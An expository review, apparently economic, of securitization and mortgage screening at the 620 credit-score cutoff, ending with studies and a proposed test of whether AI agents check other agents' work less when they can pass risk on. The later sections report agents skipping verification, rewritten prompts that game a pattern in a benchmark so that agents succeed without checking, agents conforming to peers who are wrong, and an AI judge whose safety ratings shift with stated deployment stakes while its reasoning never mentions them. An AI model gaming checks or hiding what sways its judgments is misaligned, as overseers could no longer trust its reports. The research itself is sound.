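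Mian and Sufi's *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2009) compared zip codes with many subprime borrowers to zip codes with few. Nadauld and Sherlund report that mortgage lending grew 35 percentage points faster in the subprime zip codes from 2002 to 2005. Mian and Sufi argued that neither rising incomes nor expected gains in house prices could explain the difference. They attributed it to lenders' greater willingness to lend, which they linked to securitization. Their argument depends heavily on measuring price expectations correctly, and those can't be observed directly.

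The Atlanta Fed commentary *Demand for subprime credit or higher housing prices* (2010) set out the opposite possibility, that lenders may have lent to subprime borrowers because they expected prices to rise, with securitization following. "Any loan is a good loan if prices are rising," it remarked, because the house secures the debt. The same belief would also explain looser screening even without loan sales, because a lender that expects to recover its money from the house has little reason to ask about the borrower's job, even if it plans to keep the loan.

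Later work has strengthened parts of this challenge. In *The Housing Boom and Bust*, Kaplan, Mitman and Violante (2020) built a model of the American economy in which changing beliefs about future housing demand, not easier credit, moved house prices, though credit conditions still affected foreclosures. In *Cross-Sectional Patterns of Mortgage Debt during the Housing Boom*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2021) found that the distribution of mortgage debt across income groups barely changed. They argue that earlier studies counted new loans in poorer places but missed the old loans that borrowers there were paying off. These findings weaken the claim that securitization directed large amounts of debt to poor borrowers, but they are less informative about how carefully lenders checked the people they did lend to.

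The table groups the studies by the effect their evidence bears on most directly. Jiang and colleagues appear twice because their results from before and after the sale concern different effects.

| Effect | Study | What varies | Main result | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Jiang and colleagues, before the sale | Ease of sale at 620, at one bank | Delinquency 4.5 points higher above the line | Only screening for sale changes at 620 |
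| Less effort | Purnanandam | Banks' reliance on selling when the market froze | 0.45 points more default per standard deviation | Unsold loans are a fair sample |
| Less effort | Rajan and colleagues | Growth of securitization over time | Older models underpredict defaults; half the error survives house price controls | Nothing else changed the link between scores and defaults |
| Choice of which loans to sell | Jiang and colleagues, after the sale | Sold and kept loans at one bank | 28.2 percent of sold loans delinquent, 32.9 percent of kept loans | The bank tried to sell nearly everything |
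| Choice of which loans to sell | Elul | Prime loans inside and outside private-label pools | Privately securitized loans did worse | Recorded facts make the loans comparable |
| Choice of which loans to sell | Agarwal, Chang and Yavas | Sold and kept prime loans | Lenders kept loans with more default risk | Recorded facts make the loans comparable |
| More credit | Nadauld and Sherlund | Extra buying by five investment banks | 2.5 to 6.5 percent more subprime loans per standard deviation | The five did not choose areas because of local borrowers |
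| More credit | Mian and Sufi | Subprime and prime zip codes | Lending grew 35 points faster in subprime areas | Expected house prices did not drive the difference |

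## Later standards for cutoff studies and the end of the 620 minimum, 2014 to 2026

Both sides of the dispute estimated jumps at 620 by fitting flexible curves to every score from 500 to 800, a method that statisticians have since advised against. Keys and colleagues used seventh-order polynomials, and Bubb and Kaufman used sixth-order ones for default and securitization rates. Some of these estimates are weaker under the newer standards, but the main ones still hold. Lenders, meanwhile, made 620 their own minimum score after the crisis, and in November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score from Desktop Underwriter.

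### What a high-order curve does at the cutoff

Gelman and Imbens (2019), in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, identified three problems with high-order polynomial curves. The estimates are noisy, they change with the order the researcher picks, and their confidence intervals miss the true value too often. The height of a fitted curve at 620 is a weighted sum of the outcomes at all the scores used to fit it. A straight line fitted to nearby scores uses only borrowers close to the cutoff, but when a high-order curve is fitted to the whole range, loans at 520 or 760 can also move the estimate.

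A rough calculation shows how much precision is lost by fitting seventh-order curves. If chance moves the number of loans at every score by the same typical amount, curves fitted to the 120 scores below 620 and the 181 from 620 upward estimate the jump with a standard error about as large as that amount. Straight lines through only the eight nearest scores on each side would be about as precise. The other 285 scores only help determine the bends in the curves. The Georgia and New Jersey figures are consistent with this calculation. While the laws were in force, each score had 16 loans on average, a number that chance would typically move by about four, and the standard error of the estimated jump was 4.7.

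Keys and colleagues can partly defend their results with their permutation test, in which 620 stood out from the false cutoffs. But their p-values for defaults pool all six years, so the separate yearly estimates, which range from 0.5 to 4.4 points, deserve less trust.

In *Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity*, Gelman and Imbens (2025) agreed with a critic that local straight lines and quadratics can also produce false findings. They were more concerned that researchers adjust only for the score. One study related political candidates' remaining years of life to their vote margins but left out their ages. Adding age raised the share of variation explained from 1 to 35 percent.

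Mortgage studies start from a better position, because credit scores do predict default. The advice to adjust for more variables is still hard to follow at 620, because it applies to facts settled before the treatment, such as the income of the borrower's neighborhood. Interest rates and down payments do not qualify, because they may result from the screening itself. Bubb and Kaufman had raised the same objection about documentation.

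### Whole-number scores

If scores were continuous, more data would let researchers compare loans ever closer to the cutoff. But FICO scores are whole numbers, so even Bubb and Kaufman's 12.9 million conforming loans have only 301 distinct scores, and the closest possible comparison is between 619 and 620.

A one-point difference in credit score normally makes little difference to the default rate among these loans. The rate fell from about 26.5 percent just above 620 to 15.3 percent just below 660, or roughly 0.3 percentage points per point of score, compared with a jump of 3.3 percentage points at the 620 cutoff.

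The effect on standard errors is more serious. Bubb and Kaufman's calculation treats each loan as an independent observation, which gives the conforming securitization rate a standard error of only 0.1 points. But if the fitted curve misses the true rate at each score by a few tenths of a point, more loans at those scores will not reduce that error. It is therefore safer to read the 0.6-point fall in the share of conforming loans sold as no change. The 2.0-point rise for jumbo loans needs similar caution, since Bubb and Kaufman saw no break at 620 in their plot of the rates.

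### Reading a pile-up as the result

Researchers usually test for sorting with a method that Justin McCrary published in 2008. It counts cases in narrow bins of the score, fits straight lines to the counts near the cutoff, and compares the heights of the two lines there:

θ = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

Bubb and Kaufman used McCrary's method to measure how much lending jumped at the cutoff. Their θ of 0.307 for conforming loans corresponds to a 36 percent increase. Most researchers would treat a θ well above zero as a reason to distrust the comparison.

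That use is legitimate because the pile-up appears only among people who got loans, not in the whole population. Some borrowers may have waited to apply until their scores reached 620, which could explain part of the pile-up, but among FHA and VA loans from 2008–2009 a jump remains even when loans at exactly 620 are excluded.

The usual warning still applies to default rates, because lenders chose the borrowers on each side of the line differently. In the earlier figures for conforming loans, there were 23 defaults among 100 loans just below 620 and 36 among 136 just above. If everyone who could get a loan below the line could also get one above it, the 136 borrowers above include 100 who would have got a loan on either side and 36 who would not. All 36 defaults could have come from the additional borrowers, or all could have come from the other 100. The counts therefore cannot show whether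 a borrower who would have got a loan on either side was more likely to default above the line. This problem does not invalidate the search for lax screening, because screening works by changing who gets a loan.

### What survives a narrow comparison

Both sides also made comparisons confined to scores near the cutoff. The table sets these beside their estimates from curves over the whole range.

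| Result | Curve over all scores | Scores near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Low-documentation private-label loans at 620: number | Up 782 a year | About double in the 2004 counts |
| Low-documentation private-label loans at 620: defaults | Up 1.9 points (26 percent of the average) | Up 0.4 to 1.1 points (9 to 25 percent) |
| Full-documentation private-label loans at 600: defaults | Up 1.0 point, not significant | Down 0.2 points or less |
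| Conforming loans at 620: number | No estimate | Up 36 percent |
| Conforming loans at 620: defaults | Up 3.3 points | "Similar", with no figure |
| Conforming loans at 620: share sold | Down 0.6 points | "Similar", with no figure |

The first three rows come from Keys and colleagues, and the last three from Bubb and Kaufman. The jumps in lending and defaults remain. Keys and colleagues' narrow default estimates use a different measure, the chance of being in default in a given month, but in relative terms they are no larger than the estimate from the curves. The simple gap in defaults between borrowers at 615–619 and 620–624, about 20 percent after a year, probably understates the jump, since the higher-scoring group should have been slightly safer.

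Bubb and Kaufman's objection depends most on the securitization rate being flat across 620, but the only local support for this in print is a footnote without figures. Lenders still held equal shares of conforming loans in the score bands on either side of 620, which supports the finding without relying on a fitted curve.

### Minimums that lenders set for themselves

After the crisis, lenders enforced the 620 cutoff more strictly. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2017) traces this change in FHA-insured loans, which by then made up most lending to people with low scores. In early 2009 Wells Fargo and Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, two of the largest lenders, announced a minimum score of 620 for FHA and VA loans. Within six months the average score on new FHA loans rose from 663 to 692.

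In 2010 the housing department introduced minimum scores for FHA loans of 500, or 580 for borrowers putting down less than 10 percent. It also made a stronger threat, to bar lenders whose FHA loans had too high a default rate. Its reviews of those rates would now count loans that a lender had bought from smaller firms. Wells Fargo and Bank of America then stopped buying FHA loans below 640 from other firms, though both still made some to lower-scoring borrowers through their own retail operations.

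Laufer and Paciorek conclude that difficulty in selling loans "clearly" does not explain these minimums, because the FHA's own limits were much lower. That supports Bubb and Kaufman's general point that a cutoff at 620 can exist without any change in how easily loans can be sold. Their paper also weakens one piece of Bubb and Kaufman's evidence, a 40 percent jump at 620 among FHA and VA loans made from January 2008 to June 2009. Laufer and Paciorek saw no large breaks in the scores on FHA loans made in 2008, so much of the jump probably dates from 2009. Lenders began refusing applicants outright that year, which is different from the closer checking that the GSEs had asked for in 1995.

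The episode also shows that lenders responded to risks that remained after they sold a loan. A lender that had sold an FHA loan could still have to pay for handling missed payments and could lose its place in the program, so lenders protected themselves by turning applicants away.

Laufer and Paciorek used a large panel of credit records to compare people above and below the thresholds in periods when lenders enforced them more or less strictly. For people below the thresholds, the tightening between 2008 and 2011 cut the chance of getting a mortgage in the next quarter by 0.5 percentage points, when the average chance was just under 1 percent. Total lending fell by only about 2 percent. In the published version, Laufer and Paciorek (2022) report very large effects on borrowing for up to two years, which did not reverse within four years. People who already had a mortgage and kept access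 to new credit fell behind on their debts less often, and Laufer and Paciorek suggest in the 2017 paper that this was because they could refinance.

### Fannie Mae removes the minimum

Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), dated September 24, announced the end of the 620 requirement for casefiles (the software's records of applications) created on or after November 16, 2025. The old rule required a single borrower to have a score of at least 620. For two or more borrowers, it averaged their median scores, so a couple with median scores of 560 and 690 passed with 625. Under the new rule, the software assesses credit risk from the whole application, and that risk must meet a minimum standard. Freddie Mac had dropped its minimum earlier, although accounts differ on the date.

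The change may have little effect. According to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the software does not use credit scores to assess risk, and the company expects a "negligible impact" on the number of applications it approves for purchase. Lenders must still supply a score with each loan they sell. In National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*, the GSEs' regulator said the change adjusted wording and did not relax standards. Lenders quoted in the same article expected a larger effect, particularly for people with little credit history. One of them, Hector Amendola, thought some borrowers could move from FHA loans, whose insurance premiums last for the life of the loan, to cheaper conventional ones.

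### What the change could identify

Before November 16, a lender could not ordinarily sell Fannie Mae a loan at 619 that had gone through Desktop Underwriter. Afterwards it could, if the application met the new standard. A researcher can therefore compare the gap at the cutoff on the two sides of that date:

effect of eligibility = (Y at 620 − Y at 619) before − (Y at 620 − Y at 619) after

Suppose lenders made 100 conventional loans at 620 and 20 at 619 in the months before Fannie Mae removed its minimum score, and 100 and 40 in the months after. The gap falls from 80 to 60, so eligibility accounted for 20 of the 80. The remaining 60 would come from whatever still changes at 620, such as lenders' own minimums. Changes that affect both scores equally, such as a change in interest rates, don't alter the comparison. This is useful because Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes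 minimum credit score* (2025) reports that the same update gave lenders relief from some claims over debts that borrowers had not disclosed.

There is a good chance that the comparison will find little. Lenders often set stricter rules, called overlays, than the buyers of their loans require, and the National Association of Realtors (2025) was complaining about them shortly before the change. The GSEs' risk-based pricing can also discourage loans to people with imperfect credit even when those loans are eligible (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). Many borrowers just below 620 could already get an FHA loan, so conventional lending could rise there while total lending stayed the same. Records would need to cover both FHA and conventional loans and show which loans Freddie Mac was already willing to buy.

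Even a clear effect would not isolate moral hazard. Under the old rule, applications below 620 got no risk assessment. Under the new one, the software can approve an applicant at 610, which means the lender can sell the loan and need not review the file by hand. If defaults below 620 then rose, either the ability to sell or the lighter review could be the cause, the same objection Bubb and Kaufman raised about the 2000s. The change is a cleaner test of whether the 620 cutoff outlasts the rule. If lending still jumps there years later, Fannie Mae's minimum cannot be what keeps the cutoff in place.

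The timing of the change and the choice of credit score could also mislead researchers. Lenders had more than seven weeks' notice, and one that had turned down an applicant at 612 in early November could open a new casefile after the 16th. A burst of such files would be the kind of pile-up McCrary's test normally detects, so a careful study would leave out the weeks around the change. In July 2025, the GSEs' regulator had also announced that the GSEs would accept a rival score, VantageScore 4.0. If lenders can choose between two scores, some borrowers will end up on whichever side of 620 the lender prefers.

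Published averages cannot replace monthly counts of loans below 620. Newsday reports that the average score of successful borrowers rose from 695 in 2006 to 742 in 2024, so the average was already far above 620 before the minimum ended. Evidence on defaults will take longer, because Keys and colleagues measured default 10 to 15 months after each loan was made, and the first loans under the new rule began to reach that age only in the autumn of 2026.

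## What experiments with AI agents have measured about checking other agents' work

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans the steps of a task and carries them out with tools such as a web browser. It can also hand part of its task to another agent. For example, a company might ask an agent for a report on a rival's finances. That agent asks a second to collect the sales figures, and the second asks a third to extract them from the rival's annual reports. The figures then pass back through the agents to the company.

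Screening in such a chain means checking a candidate agent, its claims or its output before passing the result up. The second agent could look up the third's record on similar jobs, give it a trial question, or compare some of its figures with the annual reports. Each check uses time and computation. If someone finds a wrong figure after the company has paid everyone, the company bears the loss, much as investors do when a borrower defaults after the lender has sold the loan.

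What the second agent stands to lose depends on its contract and instructions. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that handing over a task should also settle who has authority over it and who answers for it. They argue that current methods of dividing up tasks rely on simple rules that handle unexpected failures poorly. Their paper is a design for future systems and does not measure how carefully agents check one another now.

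*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect too little effort from agents. The customer sees only the finished work, while the agent privately chooses which model to run and how many tokens (the units of text by which providers measure computation) to use. Each extra token improves the work less than the last. If an agent pays for its own tokens and receives 30 percent of the value of its output, another dollar of computation is worthwhile for the agent only if it adds at least $3.33 of value, although the customer and the agent together would gain from anything above $1. The same arithmetic applies when an agent decides whether to use tokens to check someone else's work.

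### Paying to find a hazard in another agent's case

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turned this problem into a game for two agents. Each agent must choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent that checks loses 0.10 points and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 points by answering a simple question. It can then post a warning. The team earns its main reward only if both agents choose the best safe option.

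Malenfant ran the game with fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four leading commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid for the lookup every time, and its teams always succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 paid 90 percent of the time, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 51 percent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 27 percent. When Malenfant raised the price of a lookup from 0.15 to 0.40 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 99 to 4 percent. This is weak evidence of moral hazard because, when the price is above 0.30 points, the team does better if both agents skip the lookup.

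A separate test kept the team's gain the same and varied how much of it went to the agent that paid. A script played the partner, so a lookup always led to success and skipping it always led to failure. The agent's own gain was

net gain from a lookup = share of the team's reward − 0.35 − price of the lookup

At a price of 0.10, an agent with a 40 percent share earns 0.40 points from the lookup and gives up 0.45, a net loss of 0.05, although the team gains 0.55. The agent gains from the lookup only if its share is above 45 percent. The share affects the agent's decision in the same way that the chance of keeping a loan affected the lender's decision about a $300 check.

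Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three of them switched close to the break-even point, as the percentages of lookups show.

| Model | Agent loses 0.05 points | Agent breaks even | Agent gains 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |

Changing the agent's share by ten percentage points was therefore enough to move Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, from never checking to almost always checking. When the choice is whether or not to check, a small change in the stake can have a large effect. A modest rise in the chance of selling a loan could in principle have changed lenders' behavior in the same way.

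The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, kept checking when doing so lowered their scores. Both used the lookup more than half the time at every share and point charge tested, although Muse Spark 1.1 used it 23 percentage points more often when its share was high than when it was low. Fable 5 checked in 97.9 percent of the decisions in which checking lowered its own score. In a separate test, it always identified which action would score higher, so it had understood the payoffs. In its written reasons, it sometimes accepted the loss to keep its partner from making an unsafe choice.

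Claude Opus 4.8 fits the theory less well than it appears to in the table. It checked in 46.3 percent of all the decisions in which it stood to lose by checking, but in only 14.8 percent of those just below break-even. It must therefore have checked more often when it stood to lose more, the opposite of what moral hazard predicts.

The game shows that an agent's stake can change how often it checks. But the conditions were favorable, because the payoffs were explicit and a model could find its best action by subtraction. The second agent in the financial report would have no such numbers. The agents in the game also didn't vet anyone's work. They looked up facts for a partner and had nothing to accept, reject or pass up the chain. The setting also mattered a lot for Fable 5, which almost always checked when a script guaranteed that checking would help, but seldom did in the full game, where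 success also depended on another model.

### Success without checking

Malenfant also found that agents can stop checking and succeed more often. After an automatic method called GEPA rewrote the models' instructions to raise their scores, Muse Spark 1.1's teams went from succeeding 22 percent of the time to every time, while its lookup rate fell from 51 percent to almost zero. The new instructions exploited a pattern that Malenfant had built into the game. The option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so an agent could avoid the hazard by taking the next-best option without looking anything up.

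When Malenfant removed the pattern but kept Muse Spark 1.1's new instructions, the model's success rate fell to 12.5 percent. When the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, the model succeeded 89 percent of the time after the first change and 100 percent after the second. Claude Opus 4.8 produced three sets of instructions that succeeded every time in the original game. The set that led it to pay for every lookup kept working after both changes, while the two that avoided lookups failed, as Muse Spark 1.1's new instructions had.

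This resembles the failure of mortgage default models that worked until lenders changed how they screened borrowers. It also shows why researchers need a record of checks and not just success rates. A researcher who saw only the first set of results would have concluded that Muse Spark 1.1 had become more careful, while one who saw only the lookups might have blamed moral hazard, although nobody's stake had changed.

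### Choosing among sellers

Hiring an agent also involves choosing between candidates. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to study such choices. Agents acting for customers search for a restaurant or a building contractor, question the agents of the businesses, and pay for one of the offers they receive. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customer's gain from a purchase is

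gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the offer includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. If a customer wants a meal with outdoor seating that costs $20 on average, a suitable meal at $18 yields a gain of $22, and the same meal at a restaurant without outdoor seating yields a loss of $18. The score includes no penalty for asking about the seating.

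Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. They also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and rarely chose the third. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted every business on its list, but its customers did no better. Longer lists generally reduced customers' total gains. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, these gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

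The agents' habit of taking the first offer looks like poor screening, but it is hard to say how much it hurt their results. If the offers were equally good, as they were in a companion test of search rankings, an agent lost nothing by stopping at the first. The number of businesses an agent contacted directly measures its effort, but not whether it asked the right questions.

In another test, which is closer to checking a candidate's claims, some businesses advertised invented awards or customer reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller models sent those businesses more of their payments. An agent could do well by ignoring all such claims, so the result is only weak evidence of whether any model tried to verify them.

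Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to the agents' mistakes, not to a conflict of interest. Their design supports that reading, because every customer's agent was told to maximize the customer's gain and had nothing of its own at stake. For the same reason, the experiment does not test whether agents would question fewer sellers if someone else bore the cost of a bad purchase.

### Weak checks in working systems

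The most detailed evidence on how checks fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 records of agents at work. The records came from seven systems where several agents share a task, such as writing a program or solving a math problem. The systems ran on older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Human experts identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 of the records and agreed closely on how to classify them. A language model then labeled all the records.

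Missing or incomplete verification made up 8.2 percent of the failures, and incorrect verification another 9.1 percent. Agents assigned to verify work often checked it only superficially. For instance, a verifier might confirm that a program runs without checking whether it does what the user wanted. Because these figures are shares of all failures, they would fall if another kind of failure became more common, even if the verifiers were no more careful. They also do not show whether a check was poor because the system's designers had not asked for a thorough one or because the model was unable to carry it out.

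Cemri and colleagues report that adding a check to one system improved its results by 15.6 percent, which suggests that some of the missing checks were worth making. However, in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the earlier study, describe that figure as the most that manual changes such as rewritten prompts had achieved. The gain may therefore not be due to the check alone.

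Sebin and colleagues applied the same classification to 310 records of an agent that diagnoses computer outages, running on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. They call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but they also class it as an error from which an agent can recover. With Gemini-3-Flash, it was 52 percent more common in failed runs than in successful ones. They recommend requiring an agent to produce outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before it can declare the problem solved.

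In these runs, a single agent checked its own diagnosis and could not pass the risk to anyone else, so poor checking is common even without moral hazard. To attribute poor checks in a chain of agents to moral hazard, an experiment would have to show that the agents check better when they bear the loss themselves.

### When other agents have already answered

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested for a similar effect in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Over 22,500 runs, they gave the models tasks from three benchmarks along with conclusions attributed to up to five other models. The researchers wrote these conclusions themselves and made them wrong on purpose.

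GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly on GAIA, a benchmark of general research tasks, when it had no peers, but its accuracy fell to 43 percent with two. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, it fell from 100 to 23 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did much worse with two peers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the number of peers. Accuracy also depended on the order of the peers, and swapping two of them raised it from 37 to 61 percent in one case.

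This drop is large, but it is not clearly a drop in effort. In one setting with two peers, 68 percent of the models' written reasoning was valid, but only 23 percent of the final answers were correct. So in many runs the model worked out the right answer, then switched to the one its peers had supposedly given. Shehata and Li accept that their measure combines conformity with diffusion of responsibility. Nobody's share of the loss changed either, so an agent that copied its peers was no safer from the consequences than one that did its own work.

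The evidence is even thinner on whether an agent checks less when there are other checks besides its own. In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, a 2026 paper on software pipelines, a checking model blocked 41 percent of cases when it worked alone and 30 percent when it worked in a chain, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The missing combination

None of these studies isolates the effect of passing on risk. That would require changing only who bears the loss, as the 620 cutoff was supposed to do for lenders, and recording how the agent checks work with known faults. Malenfant changed the agent's stake but gave it no candidate to vet, while agents in the simulated market vetted candidates with a stake that never changed. Combining the two results would not isolate the effect either, because a difference between them could come from the models or the tasks as easily as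 from the stakes.

| Study | Agent's exposure to failure | Record of checking | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malenfant | Varied, as a share of the team's reward | Every paid lookup | Known, because the game sets the unsafe option |
| Bansal and colleagues | Not varied | Businesses contacted | Known for every offer |
| Cemri and colleagues | Not varied | Labels applied to records of runs | Judged from the runs, with no faults planted in advance |
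| Sebin and colleagues | Not varied | Labels applied to records of runs | Known, because the benchmark scores each diagnosis |
| Shehata and Li | Not varied | Inferred from written reasoning | Known, because the peers' answer is always wrong |

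## How to test whether an AI agent checks less when it can pass the risk on

A researcher can control an agent in ways that nobody could control a lender. The researcher can decide how much of a loss the agent bears, plant defects it should find, and record everything it looks up. The researcher can also give the same file to two fresh copies of the agent, one that bears the loss and one that passes it on, whereas a loan officer who judged the same family twice would remember the first decision.

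### One decision under two liabilities

The test uses the second agent in the chain that collected a rival's sales figures. The agent receives a table that a candidate agent has extracted from an annual report, and must accept or refuse it. It can first give up 2 points to check the table against the report. If it accepts a table with a defect, somebody loses 100 points.

Before the agent sees a table, the researcher randomly sets the chance that the agent will bear that loss at either 95 or 5 percent, and tells the agent which it is. The lower figure matches the 5 percent interest that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, required securitizers or originators to retain in mortgages they securitized. A lender under that rule bears 5 percent of every loss, whereas the agent has a 5 percent chance of bearing a whole loss, but the expected loss is the same.

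Suppose half the tables contain a defect, and the agent misses 14 percent of defects if it only reads the table and 4 percent if it also makes the check. The check then prevents a missed defect in 5 of every 100 tables. If each missed defect loses 100 points, the check saves an average of 5 points per table for an agent that bears every loss. If making the check deducts 2 points, it is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of bearing the loss is above 40 percent. The experiment's two arms must therefore set that chance on opposite sides of 40 percent. If the check deducted only 0.2 points, it would be worthwhile in both arms, and we could learn nothing about moral hazard from equal checking rates.

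The effect to estimate is the fall in checking caused by the lower liability:

screening decay = average over all tables of [C(95%) − C(5%)]

C is 1 if the agent checks a table at that liability and 0 if it doesn't. Reversing the formula's two terms and replacing checks with missed defects gives the harm done. Each table goes through both arms, so the average compares the agent with itself on the same tables.

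Everything else in the chain has to stay fixed, so the candidates' tables are stored files and the next agent is a script that accepts whatever it receives. A live partner would complicate the test. In Malenfant's game, an agent gained individually from a lookup only if the lookup deducted less than 0.15 points and its partner also checked, so its behavior depended partly on what it expected its partner to do.

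The researcher should also run both arms at the same time and in random order, with equal numbers of tables. Providers can change a model from one month to the next, and the Georgia and New Jersey comparison showed that periods of unequal length can be misleading.

### Records that the mortgage studies lacked

Keys and colleagues relied mainly on a database of sold loans, so they could not tell whether lenders were making more loans or selling more of them. A test should therefore record every table, including those the agent refused and those whose risk it kept. An agent can avoid losses without checking anything by refusing every table that looks slightly odd. If it refuses 150 of 500 sound tables when it bears the loss and 10 when it doesn't, the extra refusals don't by themselves show that it checks more carefully. Lenders may likewise have turned away sound applicants just below 620,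 since the jump in lending there was too large to come from catching bad risks alone.

Economists also had to infer screening from defaults, because nobody had recorded what lenders looked at. A researcher testing an agent can log each page it opens and each figure it compares, but must separate decisions not to check from replies the test could not read. In Malenfant's game, Muse Spark 1.1's lookups fell from 77 to 3 percent as the price rose from zero to 0.40 points, but its share of validly formatted replies also fell, from 72 to 3 percent. Much of the apparent drop in checking may therefore have been malformed output.

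An agent's written reasoning cannot replace the log. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 stored responses were safe. Each model judged every response under a neutral prompt and under three prompts that each added one sentence about how the scores would affect the judged model. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, rated 33.1 percent of the subtly harmful responses to one benchmark as unsafe under the neutral prompt, but only 23.3 percent when the added sentence said that high scores would lead to deployment. A keyword search of its reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of 4,560 judgments. The search could have missed unusual wording, but a researcher who read only the reasoning would have found no sign of the shift.

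Gupta and colleagues used the same responses under every prompt, so they could attribute changes to the added sentence. The mortgage studies lacked this control because lenders accepted different borrowers on the two sides of 620. An agent test should use the same tables in every arm, with planted defects such as a figure from the wrong year or thousands in place of millions.

The defects should not follow a pattern that the agent could learn instead of checking. Muse Spark 1.1's rewritten instructions followed such a pattern, and Malenfant later countered this by training on matched versions of each case that looked identical to the agent but had different hidden hazards. The researcher can do the same by pairing one table with two versions of the annual report, only one of which agrees with it, so that the agent has to open the report to know whether the table is sound.

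The lottery that decides who bears the loss should come after the agent has accepted or refused each table. Mortgage buyers chose among finished loans, so the difference between sold and kept loans reflected both buyers' choices and lenders' care. With a lottery, the tables the agent keeps and those it passes on should have the same share of defects within each arm, apart from chance. A clear gap would suggest that the agent had learned the result before deciding or that the assignment had failed. A separate arm could let the agent choose which tables to pass on, to measure adverse selection without mixing it into the main estimate.

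The analysis must not select tables by anything the agent decides. Keys and colleagues chose low-documentation loans, but lenders' screening partly determined how much paperwork a borrower gave. Comparing only the tables that the agent checked would be the equivalent mistake. Suppose an agent that bears the loss checks 900 of 1,000 tables and finds defects in 450, while one that passes the loss on checks the 200 most suspicious and finds defects in 160. The careless agent then has a defect rate of 80 percent among the tables it checked, compared with 50 percent for the careful one.

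Bubb and Kaufman defined their main subgroups only by loan size, year and government insurance, which they considered settled before screening. In the test, it would likewise be safe to divide the tables by the length of the annual report and the type of defect.

### An instruction, a liability, or both

Much of the mortgage dispute concerned two things that might have changed at 620, the lender's instructions and its chance of selling the loan. In an experiment, a researcher can change them separately. The researcher gives each table a score out of 100 and sets the cutoff at 67, because a model may already treat a round number such as 70 as a pass mark. The same table appears with a score of 66 in some runs and 67 in others. Since the tables on the two sides of the cutoff are identical apart from the score, the researcher can estimate the effect without fitting a curve.

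In half of the runs, the instructions tell the agent to examine tables scoring below 67 in more detail. Independently, in half of the runs, the agent's chance of bearing a loss drops from 95 percent below 67 to 5 percent at 67 and above, while in the other half it stays at 95 percent at every score. This gives four cells. A jump means that the agent checks less at 67 than at 66 and misses more defects as a result.

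| Instruction at the line | Liability changes at the line | Securitization theory predicts | Origination theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No jump | No jump |
| Yes | No | No jump | Jump |
| No | Yes | Jump | No jump |
| Yes | Yes | Jump | Jump |

The low-documentation private-label loans at the center of the dispute resemble only the cell with both an instruction to check and a chance to pass the risk on. Underwriting software and some lenders' manuals called for closer checking below 620, while rating agencies' models gave buyers a reason to prefer loans above it. Both theories predict a jump in that cell, so finding one could not decide between them. Bubb and Kaufman's conforming loans, which were securitized at about the same rate on both sides of 620, look more like the cell with only an instruction. Neither side found a group of lenders whose chance of selling changed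 at 620 but who had no instruction to check more closely below it.

Suppose the checking rate falls at the line by 1 percentage point with neither the instruction nor the liability, 15 with the instruction alone, 4 with the liability alone, and 18 with both. The liability adds 3 points to the fall with or without the instruction (4 − 1 and 18 − 15). A researcher who tested only the combination might attribute the whole 18-point fall to the liability.

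The two causes may also overlap. If each alone produced a fall of 15 points and the two together produced the same 15, removing either one would leave the fall in place. Both theories would then be right about what can cause a fall, but neither could identify a single cause of the fall in the cell with both.

The wording of these sentences needs as much care as their content. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how hints in a prompt sway language models that judge other agents' work. Telling the judge that a particular failure was present swayed it far more than asking it to look for that failure. Hints also had about twice as much effect in the system prompt or the final message as in the middle of the record under review.

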